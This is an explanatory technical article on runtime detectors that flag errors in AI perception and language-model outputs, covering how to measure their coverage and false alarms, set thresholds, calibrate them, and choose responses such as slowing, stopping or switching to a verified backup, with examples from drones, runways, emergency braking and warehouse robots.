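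The detector removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on how well it sorted landing sites, but about a third when scored on the site where the drone would actually have come down. The first score ignores false alarms, in which the detector rejects a good site. These are dangerous in an emergency landing because the remaining options may be worse, or the drone may have to come down by parachute over a road. In some cases, the Safety Gain was negative, meaning the drone would have been safer without the detector.

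### Counting only the hazardous misses

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the same three measures to photographs from real roads. They trained several detectors to predict whether a network had missed an object, based on conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. For comparison, they included a detector that raised alarms at random.

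They first counted every overlooked object, so more than a third of the images counted as errors. The random detector achieved a Safety Gain of 0.20, slightly higher than two of the trained detectors (0.18 and 0.19). They then counted only misses that could make the car run into a stopped car ahead. These occurred in about 0.5% of the images, so no detector could achieve a large Safety Gain, and the highest was 0.0048. The detector that achieved it had an Availability Cost of 0.77, meaning it rejected more than three-quarters of the images.

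In this second test, Salvi and colleagues' own detector, which expresses its decisions as readable rules, had an Availability Cost of only 0.03 but a Safety Gain of zero. They nevertheless say in their abstract that it increases safety more than its competitors. They attribute the low gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the network was unreliable, which left little for a detector to do. That is a fair point, but it also supports restricting the operating conditions instead of adding the detector.

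Small differences between these detectors probably mean little. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every detector in a test, because the total depends only on the network, but in the first test the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. The same check works on any paper that reports both measures.

### Three detectors for a runway network

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of the measures in their experiment with a network that finds runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, about 447. The last column of this table gives the Safety Gain that the same number of random alarms would have achieved.

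| Detector | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Gain from random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude of the aircraft | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Simple image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| The network's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three together | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the three detectors caught 48% of the errors, about 215 images. They also rejected about 688 images on which the network was right, 31% of the whole set, so roughly three in four rejections were wrong. Random alarms on the same number of images would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the detector that examined the network's internal values did much better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random alarms would have.

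Even these figures measure errors rather than danger. The researchers counted an image as an error if the area shared by the network's box and the runway was less than 70% of the total area the two covered. A slightly misplaced box in one image may do no harm during a landing, because the camera supplies a long series of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

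In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the images with excessive brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths. The detector that checks image properties is meant for such changes. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the detector caught every error by rejecting every image. In the thickest fog, the network was still right on about 71% of the images, but the detector rejected nearly all of those as well. They consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That reasoning would not hold at an airport with frequent fog, where the detector could often reject correct results.

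The same detector did badly on frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. At medium strength, it rejected 19% of the images and caught 16% of the errors, slightly worse than chance. The detector that examines internal values did badly on noise, catching 6% of the errors at the strongest level while rejecting 13% of the images. It works on the values behind each box that the network draws, so it probably has nothing to examine when the network draws no box.

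Measured coverage also depends heavily on the mix of test images. The image-property detector caught 20% of the errors on the original images and all of those under medium defocus blur. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it would catch 74% of the errors. If only one image in a hundred were blurred in use, it would catch 22%. Most testers add many disturbed images to their test sets, so they have to weight the results by how often each disturbance occurs in practice.

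### Unusual inputs and actual errors

For years, researchers mostly tested detectors on how well they recognised unusual inputs, assuming that a network is reliable on anything that resembles its training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by asking what a perfect detector of unusual inputs would achieve. They already knew which of their test images were unusual, so they could simulate such a detector by rejecting all of these and accepting all others.

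They paired each of three collections of ordinary photographs with nine sets of unusual images and tried two networks on every pairing, which gave 54 tests. Some of the unusual images contained new kinds of object, some were blurred or similarly damaged, and some contained small changes designed to fool a network. Even in the tests with new objects, where the network could not be right about an unusual image, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images, which such a detector accepts by definition. It missed a larger share in the tests with damaged and manipulated images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

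The choice of test also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors on all 54 tests and found that the detectors ranked differently for finding unusual images than for finding errors. One detector, Outside-the-Box, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unusual images, so a buyer who relied on the usual rankings could easily have overlooked it.

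The meaning of "unusual" is also unclear. In one demonstration, the researchers brightened photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no natural point at which the photographs become unusual. It is usually much clearer whether the network has named the object correctly, and testers can check this against the labels they already have.

Li and colleagues give another reason not to assume that a detector's results on one set of unusual images will hold for another. They looked for the parts of a network's internal values that best separated ordinary photographs from one unusual collection. Using only those parts improved detection for that collection but worsened it for others. Designers therefore can't tune such a detector for a strange object unless they know in advance what kind will turn up.

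Unfamiliarity can still be useful as one signal among several, but it is a mistake to judge a detector by how well it spots unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues point out that most existing detectors can be scored on how well they catch the network's errors without any redesign. They also improved one detector slightly by changing the examples of safe input it was given. Designers usually include all of the network's training images, even the few that the network gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the share of errors the detector caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

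### Detectors that predict the network's failures

Some recent detectors learn directly from examples of failure. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for a network that finds people in photographs. They ran the network on about 64,000 photographs and labelled each one by whether the network had missed anyone. The detector takes the network's internal values and a description of the same photograph from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It turns each into a list of 64 numbers and calculates the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small when the network has found everyone in the photograph and large when it has missed someone.

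The researchers then tried the detector on 2,693 new photographs, with a threshold meant to reject 5% of those on which the network had made no such mistake. The network found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs and 84.5% of those in the photographs the detector accepted. When three detectors of unusual inputs, which used the same network's internal values, selected the photographs instead, the network found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the accepted photographs.

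Part of this advantage comes from training, because the new detector learned from labelled failures while the other three were given only examples of success. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a fairer comparison with a simpler detector, which learned from the same labels but used only the description from DINO. It reached 69.1%. The 84.5% also leaves out everyone in the rejected photographs, so it does not measure coverage. Some of the new detector's score may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where the network is likely to overlook at least one person.

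The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar images. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the detector raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including bad weather, cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. Detectors of unusual inputs outperformed this detector on two of the six. The paper's conclusion states that the detector also achieves 85% on new kinds of image, but the paper's results contradict this. A detector trained on past failures seems to work best when new failures resemble them.

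*TRIM* applies the same idea to lidar and comes closer to counting dangerous errors. Yatbaz and colleagues labelled a frame as bad only if the network had missed a road user within 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. Their detector summarises the network's internal values over four frames, which span a second and a half, because objects often disappear from view gradually. Using several frames raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. However, to catch 95% of the bad frames, the detector had to raise alarms on 76% of the good ones. The researchers recommend it as a low-overhead additional signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

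The network's confidence was also tested as an alarm signal and did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. A pedestrian the network misses has no confidence score. A likely reason for the poor result is that the network misses objects mostly in crowded scenes, where it also gives very high confidence to some of the objects it does detect.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a detector that checks whether a network has the right grounds for its answer by looking for the internal features on which its answers normally depend. If they are absent, the system discards the answer, even if the image looks ordinary and the network is confident. This addresses errors that other checks tend to miss, but a designer would still have to measure how many dangerous errors it catches.

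### A procedure for estimating coverage

1. **Choose the harm to count.** The hazard analysis for the system should supply it, for example "the robot touches a person while moving". If some harms are worse than others, give each a weight before testing starts. Otherwise it is tempting to choose weights that favour the detector.

2. **Test the whole system.** Include the real braking distance, the delay before the response and whatever happens after a stop. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests of the network on its own had not found.

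3. **Collect runs in which the AI function makes dangerous errors.** Ordinary operation may supply too few, so testers usually have to add disturbances such as glare or fog. Record how often each condition occurs in real use, and weight the runs accordingly.

4. **Replay every run with and without the detector.** Both versions should start from the same situation and use the same random numbers. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which alarms made a simulated car brake. Its authors ran 20 traffic situations 50 times each and repeated the runs without a detector, using the same random seeds. They also made sure that the detector had not met the scene in training.

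5. **Sort the pairs of runs by outcome.** Let A be the weighted number of runs in which harm occurs only without the detector, B the number in which it occurs both times, and C the number in which it occurs only with the detector. Coverage is then k = A ÷ (A + B). The runs in C show harm that the detector causes, which belongs on the other side of the condition, in a × c2 or s. If C is larger than A and the harms are equally serious, the detector makes the system more dangerous.

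6. **Repeat the comparison with random alarms.** They should be as frequent as the detector's own and trigger the same response. A detector that stops a robot half the time will prevent many collisions whether or not it can recognise an error.

7. **Check the estimate against real operation.** A simulator leaves out some of the conditions that a real system meets, and a recording can't show what would have happened after a different response. Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording all images and sensor readings so that people can label the errors afterwards, and repeating the evaluation periodically as conditions change. The estimate also needs repeating whenever the AI function is retrained, because the new version will make different errors.

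## Counting false alarms and setting the threshold

Coverage determines the left side of the condition f × k × c1 > a × c2 + s. The right side depends on a, the number of false alarms per hour, which test reports rarely give. They usually give the share of harmless frames that triggered an alarm, and even a tiny share can mean several alarms an hour when the detector runs all day.

### When nearly every alarm is false

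Suppose a learned detector on the warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false alarm. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it raises an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. Suppose also that the AI function makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and that the detector catches 90% of these errors in time. In 10,000 hours, the robot will stop for an average of 36,000 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 40,000 is real.

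This detector is right in 99.99% of its decisions. Its alarms are nearly all false because it has 360 million opportunities to raise a false alarm for every opportunity to catch an error. Statisticians call the frequency of the event being looked for the base rate, and the effect of a low one follows from a short formula:

share of alarms that are correct = f × k ÷ (f × k + a)

Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught every dangerous error, one alarm in 36,000 would be real. Cutting the chance of a false alarm to a tenth of its current value helps much more, making one alarm in 4,000 real. For half the alarms to be real, the chance of a false alarm at each decision would have to be 1 in 400 million, which is too low to verify by testing the detector on a few thousand images.

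A detector can be worth having even if only a low share of its alarms are correct. Under the condition, leaving s aside, this one is worth having if a collision does more than 40,000 times as much harm as an unneeded stop. That might be true of a slow robot that loses a few seconds each time, but it is much less likely for a car on a motorway, where unneeded braking can itself cause a collision.

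### Alarms that come in bursts

The figure of 3.6 an hour is a count of decisions, but the people in the warehouse are affected by how often the robot stops. If sunlight on a wet floor sets off the detector for ten seconds, it produces 100 false decisions and one stop. If all false alarms came in bursts of 100, the robot would stop about once in 28 hours, and about one stop in 400 would be justified. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as one alarm before counting, and use the same unit for a and c2.

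Bursts also make short tests unreliable. If false alarms occur independently at an average of 3.6 an hour, only about 3% of hours would pass without one. If they come in bursts of 100 at the same average rate, more than 96% of hours would pass without one, so a tester who picked a cloudy morning could easily conclude that the detector never raises false alarms.

Designers often require a warning to persist over several frames before the system responds. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring two frames in a row would reduce 3.6 false alarms an hour to about one every 2,800 hours. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so their errors are not independent. Suppose half of all false frames are followed by another. The 3.6 false frames an hour then form 1.8 bursts, of which 0.9 last at least two frames and 0.45 at least three, so each extra frame required only halves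 the rate of false alarms.

The delay, however, is certain. At ten frames a second, waiting for a fifth frame adds 0.4 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 60 cm and a car at 80 km/h covers almost 9 metres. A strict rule can also miss real errors. If the detector has a 90% chance of flagging a dangerous error in each frame, independently, it will flag the error in all of the first five frames only 59% of the time. Requiring any three of those five frames raises the chance of meeting the rule to 99%. Whatever the rule, the assessor has to measure k with the rule switched on.

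### Choosing the threshold

The "receiver operating characteristic" is a trade-off curve that plots the share of dangerous errors caught against the share of harmless decisions that set off an alarm, at every possible threshold. The AUROC is named after this curve.

Moving along the curve to catch more errors can add many false alarms. For the lidar detector that Yatbaz and colleagues tested, catching 95% of the bad frames instead of 80% raised the share of good frames that set off an alarm from half to 76%. In 1,000 frames, about 150 of them bad, that means catching about 22 more bad frames and raising about 220 more false alarms. The change makes sense only if missing a bad frame does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

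A general rule for choosing the threshold comes from rewriting the expected harm per hour, without s, as the harm of one decision:

expected harm = p × (1 − k) × c1 + (1 − p) × F × c2

Here p is the probability that the AI function is making a dangerous error at that moment, and F is the share of harmless decisions that set off the detector's alarm. The best threshold minimizes this sum.

The same rule can be applied to a single decision. If the probability of a dangerous error, given everything the detector has measured, is q, then staying silent costs q × c1 on average and raising an alarm costs (1 − q) × c2. The detector should raise an alarm when

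q > c2 ÷ (c1 + c2).

If a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as an unneeded stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above about 0.1%. It should therefore stop even when there is a 99.8% chance that nothing is wrong, so a well-chosen threshold may produce mostly false alarms. But detectors seldom output a trustworthy probability. A designer who has only a raw score needs to work from counts along the curve instead.

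Giving misses and false alarms equal weight is seldom right, and it can lead to too few alarms or too many. A designer who picks the threshold with the highest accuracy gives one miss the same weight as one false alarm. The detector should then raise an alarm only when a dangerous error is more likely than not, and with one such error in 360 million decisions, almost no evidence is strong enough for that. Another common choice is the threshold that maximizes k − F, which gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. In the robot example, this treats one collision as being as bad as 360 million unneeded stops.

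Nobody knows c1 and c2 exactly, so it helps to repeat the calculation with their ratio ten times higher and ten times lower. If the best threshold barely changes, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. The threshold can vary by location. Aircraft warning systems suppress some alerts near the ground, and a warehouse robot could use a more sensitive setting in aisles where people walk. The value of c2 can also rise with the number of false alarms, because operators who have seen thousands of them may stop reacting.

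### Using held-out data to limit false alarms

Once the designer has decided how many false alarms are tolerable, calibration can find a threshold that respects the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a July 2026 workshop paper, describes two ways of doing this for large language models (LLMs), which generate text. A second model, the verifier, reads the text as it appears and scores how safe it seems after each step. The detector raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. (The score measures safety, so here a low value is the bad sign.)

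The researchers define two risks:

- **False-alarm risk** is the probability that the score falls below the threshold at some step, given that the complete text is safe.
- **Missed-detection risk** is the probability that the score never falls below the threshold, given that the text is unsafe.

Both definitions apply to a whole text, however many steps it has. In a text with 50 steps, the detector has 50 chances to raise a false alarm, so the risk for the whole text can be substantial even when the risk at each step is tiny.

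Calibration needs texts that people or a trusted program have already labelled, and that nobody used to train the verifier. To limit false alarms, the designer takes the n safe ones and counts how many would set off an alarm at each possible threshold. Call this count A. The first method selects the most sensitive threshold for which

(A + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm risk. The added 1 treats the next, unseen text as a false alarm, which is the worst case. With 999 safe texts and a limit of 1%, the designer can accept a threshold that produces up to nine false alarms among them.

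This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. The second method protects against that by requiring an upper confidence bound on the risk, rather than the estimate itself, to stay below ε. For the same 999 texts and 95% confidence, the bound used in the paper allows three false alarms instead of nine. This makes the detector less sensitive, so it will miss more.

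The researchers tested both methods on solutions to math problems, where "unsafe" meant wrong, and on harmful conversations. They compared these methods with e-valuators, more complicated detectors that learn how the scores of good and bad texts differ at each step. The two simple methods kept false alarms within the chosen limits. One version of the e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models used for the math problems. On these problems, the e-valuators tended to catch more wrong answers, but much later than the simple detectors, which raised their correct alarms after about half of the steps.

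A limit on false alarms does not guarantee a low miss rate. When the researchers replaced the verifier's score with the language model's own confidence in its words, the detector could still meet the false-alarm limit, but at a limit of about 30% it caught only around half of the wrong answers, compared with more than 90% using the verifier. A designer can instead limit misses by calibrating on unsafe texts, but must then accept whatever false-alarm rate results, and would need a better score to reduce both kinds of error.

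The limit on false-alarm risk also doesn't determine what share of alarms are correct. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. If a detector flagged 10% of correct answers, 1,000 problems would produce about 90 false alarms for Claude Haiku and 26 for Mistral. There would be at most 100 correct alarms for Claude Haiku and 740 for Mistral. Even a detector that caught every wrong answer would be wrong in nearly half of its alarms about Claude Haiku.

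Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of data and checking, whatever statistical method the designer uses. For a robot, the designer could treat each hour of operation as one "text". To show that no more than one hour in 1,000 contains a false alarm, the first method needs at least 999 recorded hours without one, and the second needs about 3,000 at 95% confidence. Someone also has to check that the AI function made no dangerous error in those hours.

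### When the data shift

The guarantees assume that the calibration data and the data in use come from the same distribution and are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The researchers did not test what happens when these assumptions fail, as they often will in a warehouse because the seasons change, the stock moves and engineers retrain the network.

A change in the mix of conditions can push the risk of a false alarm above the limit, even if the detector behaves the same way in each condition. Suppose that low sun shines through the loading doors in 5% of the calibration hours, that a fifth of those hours contain a false alarm, and that the other hours contain none. The overall risk is 1%, as guaranteed. If low sun occurs in a quarter of the hours in winter, the risk rises to 5%. The guarantee covers only the average over all hours, so people working near the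 loading doors already had a 20% risk in the hours with low sun.

The scores can also shift, as they did in thick fog during the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues. A fixed threshold chosen in clear weather would not have limited false alarms there.

Shifts that reduce alarms are harder to notice. If new lighting makes the detector rate every image as safer, false alarms become rarer and misses more common, and staff may well mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement. An unexplained fall in alarms is therefore as good a reason to recalibrate as a rise.

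### Safety classifiers around language models

Providers of language models use safety classifiers to screen requests and answers for harmful content. When a classifier raises a false alarm, someone with a harmless request receives a refusal or an answer that breaks off. This is unlikely to injure anyone, but providers handle so many requests that even a low false-alarm rate affects many people.

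*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* reports tests of two such classifiers on research datasets rather than traffic from a commercial service. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored conversations between a language model and people trying to provoke harmful answers. The other classifier was a small model trained specifically to judge unfinished text. Both detectors stayed within their false-alarm limits. The specialised one caught nearly all the harmful texts, while the one based on Llama Guard always caught less than 80% of them.

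These results help to show what a provider would need, though they don't give the rate of wrongful refusals in a commercial service. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. It would stop 80 harmful and about 5,000 harmless conversations out of 100,000, so about one intervention in 63 would be justified. A service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 50,000 of them. To bring that down to 100, the provider would need a false-alarm risk of 1 in 10,000, and would therefore have to calibrate the classifier on at least 9,999 safe conversations, none of which set off the alarm.

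Applying a threshold takes almost no compute, but producing the score can take a lot. A separate verifier adds a second forward pass (a run through a neural network) at every step. In the test with Mistral-7B, the verifier was about as large as the model it was checking. Using the language model's own confidence as the score takes almost no extra compute, but it caught only around half of the wrong answers.

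A system can use less compute by running a light check on every conversation and a heavier one only on those the first check flags, an approach the researchers suggest for future work. If the first check flags 5% of conversations, the second has to read only those, and it can also clear many of the false alarms. But the system now catches a harmful conversation only if both checks flag it. If each check catches 90% of harmful conversations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 81%.

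### Braking for no reason

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars provides a much larger field test, with physical consequences. It applies the brakes when its sensors indicate an imminent collision. AEB mostly backs up a human driver instead of an AI function, but its designers face the same trade-off. Nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds now have it under a voluntary commitment by 20 manufacturers, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

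A US standard, known as FMVSS 127, goes further and sets performance tests. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires cars to avoid touching a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian dummy in a series of test situations. It also contains two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight:

- **Steel trench plate.** The car drives towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 mm thick, like those that cover roadworks.
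- **Pass-through.** The car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles, one on each side of its lane, with a gap of 4.5 metres between them.

Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to whatever braking the driver applies. At 0.25 g, a car loses about 9 km/h every second. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wanted a limit of zero because passengers notice braking of 0.25 g and it could distract the driver. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), kept the limit. It explained in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that light automatic braking is hard to distinguish from the slowing caused by wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and that braking below the limit is unlikely to cause a crash.

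Several industry groups opposed the two tests. They argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and that two scenes are weak evidence of how often a system brakes unnecessarily on real roads. NHTSA agreed that the tests were far from comprehensive but still considered them worthwhile because they guard against known weaknesses of earlier sensors.

The objection is still serious for anyone trying to estimate the false alarm rate, a. A car that wrongly braked at one steel plate in ten would have an 81% chance of passing two runs, one with driver braking and one without, so the tests can expose a gross fault but can't establish the rate.

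The standard is much stricter about misses. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, proposed requiring cars to avoid pedestrians completely only at speeds up to 30 km/h. At higher speeds, its proposal would have allowed contact at up to 25 km/h, which it argued would reduce false braking. NHTSA refused because it considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed. This effectively gives c1 an extremely high value, which probably encourages manufacturers to set more sensitive thresholds, while the two false-activation tests only weakly discourage this.

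The standard is not yet binding, and most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. The extension is not final, although the agency's announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, and it asked for data on false braking and its dangers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay", according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The Alliance has also challenged the standard in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported in April that the case had been on hold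 since February 2025.

### What complaints can and can't reveal

NHTSA, the US regulator, considered making cars store data whenever automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut their speed by more than 20 km/h, which would have given an approximate count of activations. Volkswagen replied that judging whether an activation was justified would usually require camera images, which most current cars can't store, and NHTSA left the requirement out. Public evidence about false braking therefore comes largely from complaints.

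The largest of the Honda investigations began in February 2022, when NHTSA cited 278 complaints that Accord and CR-V models had braked without cause. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. After adding reports from Honda and other sources and removing duplicates, the agency counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. It moved the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the investigation covered about 3 million vehicles and 2,876 complaints, which is probably the complaint total from all sources.

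That is roughly one report for every 1,000 vehicles. If each car was driven for 300 hours a year over four years, that is one report per 1.25 million hours of driving, approximately. The true rate of false braking must be higher, perhaps much higher, because most drivers who are startled by their brakes don't write to a regulator. But some reports may describe justified braking. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits, while many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or had called it normal.

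The figures give a similarly rough idea of c2. There was about one alleged crash for every 60 reports, but drivers who crash are far more likely to complain, so the risk from a typical false activation is probably much lower. In a separate case covering 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 reports and three alleged crashes, or about one crash for every 160 reports. These models had more reports per vehicle than the Accord and CR-V, but a smaller share of the reports involved an alleged crash.

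A problem can affect many cars without leading to a recall. In July 2026, the agency closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency was judging a × c2, which can be small even when a is high enough that drivers complain.

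## Choosing what the system does after an alarm

The harm from a false alarm, c2, depends on what the alarm triggers, so designers can reduce it without changing the detector. On Flight 903, a warning mark beside the roll reading would have hindered the pilots much less than the blank screens did. But the response also affects coverage, k, because a milder response averts fewer of the errors that the detector finds.

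### From a log entry to a full stop

The mildest response is to log the alarm and let the system continue. A false alarm then wastes only the time of whoever reads the log, but a correct alarm doesn't prevent any immediate harm. It can only help engineers fix the fault before it recurs, so a late alarm is nearly as useful as a prompt one. Logging is mainly useful for trials, in which a company can run a new detector for months and count its false alarms before connecting it to the brakes.

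**Warning a person** also does little harm when the alarm is false, although each false alarm takes some of the person's attention and reduces their trust. A late warning matters much more than a late log entry. An investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres in that time, before the driver begins to brake. A warning therefore has to come earlier than automatic braking would, when the evidence is weaker and false alarms are more likely.

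**Reducing speed** delays a robot by a few seconds if the alarm is false. On a road, it may also surprise the driver behind. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so slowing down gives the AI function more time to correct its own error. It also makes any collision less severe, even if the alarm comes late. Reducing speed is therefore a sensible response to vague alarms, such as one for an unfamiliar image.

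**Switching to a simpler backup** reduces performance for as long as the backup is in control. The handover is also risky because, if the alarm is late, the backup may take over in a situation it cannot recover from.

**Stopping** is usually the most disruptive response to a false alarm, and how well it works depends heavily on timing. A car travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop. If it starts braking a tenth of a second too late to stop before an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h.

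### Matching the response to the evidence

A system can have several responses and choose between them according to how likely a dangerous error is. For each response, the expected harm is

q × (1 − e) × c1 + (1 − q) × c2

As before, q is the probability of a dangerous error given what the detector has measured, and c1 is the harm if nothing averts it. The new term, e, is the share of such errors that the response averts. Each response has its own e and c2.

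Here are some invented figures for the warehouse robot. The unit of harm is one unneeded stop, and a collision counts as 1,000.

| Response | Share of collisions averted (e) | Harm if unneeded (c2) | Best choice when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0 | 0 | below 0.017% |
| Slow down | 60% | 0.1 | between 0.017% and 0.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 1 | above 0.3% |

If the robot can only stop or carry on, it should stop whenever q is above about 0.11%. If it can also slow down, it can use the same detector to react to much weaker evidence and still make fewer full stops.

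The right response can also depend on the obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. This avoids many needless stops, but it requires the system to tell pedestrians from vehicles, which is the kind of judgement the detector was supposed to check.

### When stopping is unsafe

A car that stops in a live traffic lane may be hit from behind, and it can block an ambulance. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup has to keep flying it or find somewhere to land, and the drone test showed that rejecting a landing site can leave only worse ones. A surgical robot can hold its instruments still, but one may be pressing on tissue that moves as the patient breathes. In these settings, the designer has to work out the safest state to move to from each point in the task.

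For self-driving cars, engineers call the state that the car should reach after a failure a minimal risk condition. Exponent's report sets out the scheme used by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, which sorted malfunctions into five levels:

1. The car has a minor fault and finishes its shift.
2. A safety system has a tolerable fault, and the car returns to its depot, under stricter driving limits if necessary.
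3. The car's performance has suffered, so it pulls over at the side of the road.
4. The main driving system has partly failed. A secondary system slows the car gradually and steers it out of high-risk places such as intersections.
5. The main driving system has failed completely, and the car stops quickly in its lane with its hazard lights on.

Pulling over takes working sensors, steering and a correct map, while braking in a straight line takes very little. It is therefore hard to avoid having the least capable cars end up stopped in their lane, where they are most exposed to traffic. Before choosing a response, a designer should list the parts it relies on and check whether the alarm gives reason to doubt any of them.

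### Switching to a verified controller

The best-known design for switching to a backup is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. A high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, runs the system most of the time. A switching rule gives control to a simple, verified backup when the system gets close to an unsafe state.

The design's safety depends on switching to the backup while it can still keep the system safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system starts in a set of states where the backup always has a safe action that keeps the system in that set. If the system leaves the set, the proof no longer applies, however carefully engineers have verified the backup.

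Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second and its backup slows it at 1 m/s². Once braking starts, the robot needs 1.1 metres to stop. If the check and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to react, the robot covers another 0.45 metres first, so the limit for switching to the backup has to be at least 1.6 metres from a worker. If the designer forgot the delay and set the limit at 1.1 metres, the robot would hit the worker at almost 1 metre a second, even though the backup braked as specified. A much larger margin would avoid this, but the robot would then switch to its backup every time it passed someone at a safe distance.

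The handover can go wrong in other ways. Both controllers may send commands to the same brakes, so the system needs a way to choose between them. The backup may take over halfway through a turn, even though it was designed and tested mainly for driving straight. The system also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the alarm clears, it may switch back and forth several times a second near the alarm limit. MiR prevents this with little downside by requiring the field to stay clear for two seconds before the robot moves again.

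### What Synergistic Simplex changes

Perception Simplex, the lidar-based design from the introduction, applies this idea to obstacle detection. Its only response is a full stop, and a parked car in the next lane can trigger it. Synergistic Simplex keeps the verified lidar detector but lets the two sides exchange information, with the aim of stopping less often without weakening the guarantee.

The safety layer contains the verified detector and the backup. When the AI function proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends it the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it; otherwise, the safety layer brakes.

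Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends in a safe action. The car can only carry out the original plan, the revised plan or the backup's braking. Either plan must first pass the check, so it is safe as long as the check never approves an unsafe action. The braking is safe as long as the car is still in a state that the backup can handle. The theorem does not account for the time that replanning takes, so a designer has to add this time to the switching margin.

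The other link lets the safety layer use some of the AI function's output. Certification standards prohibit this for unverified output, since an error could spread to the component that is supposed to catch it. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the output comes from a function that neither feeds into the monitored one nor depends on it. In their example, the safety layer uses the AI's lane detection. If the network misses an obstacle but detects the lanes correctly, the car is as safe as under Perception Simplex. They also prove that the guarantee would fail if the safety layer used output from an earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle network, because one fault could then cause errors in both the network and its checker.

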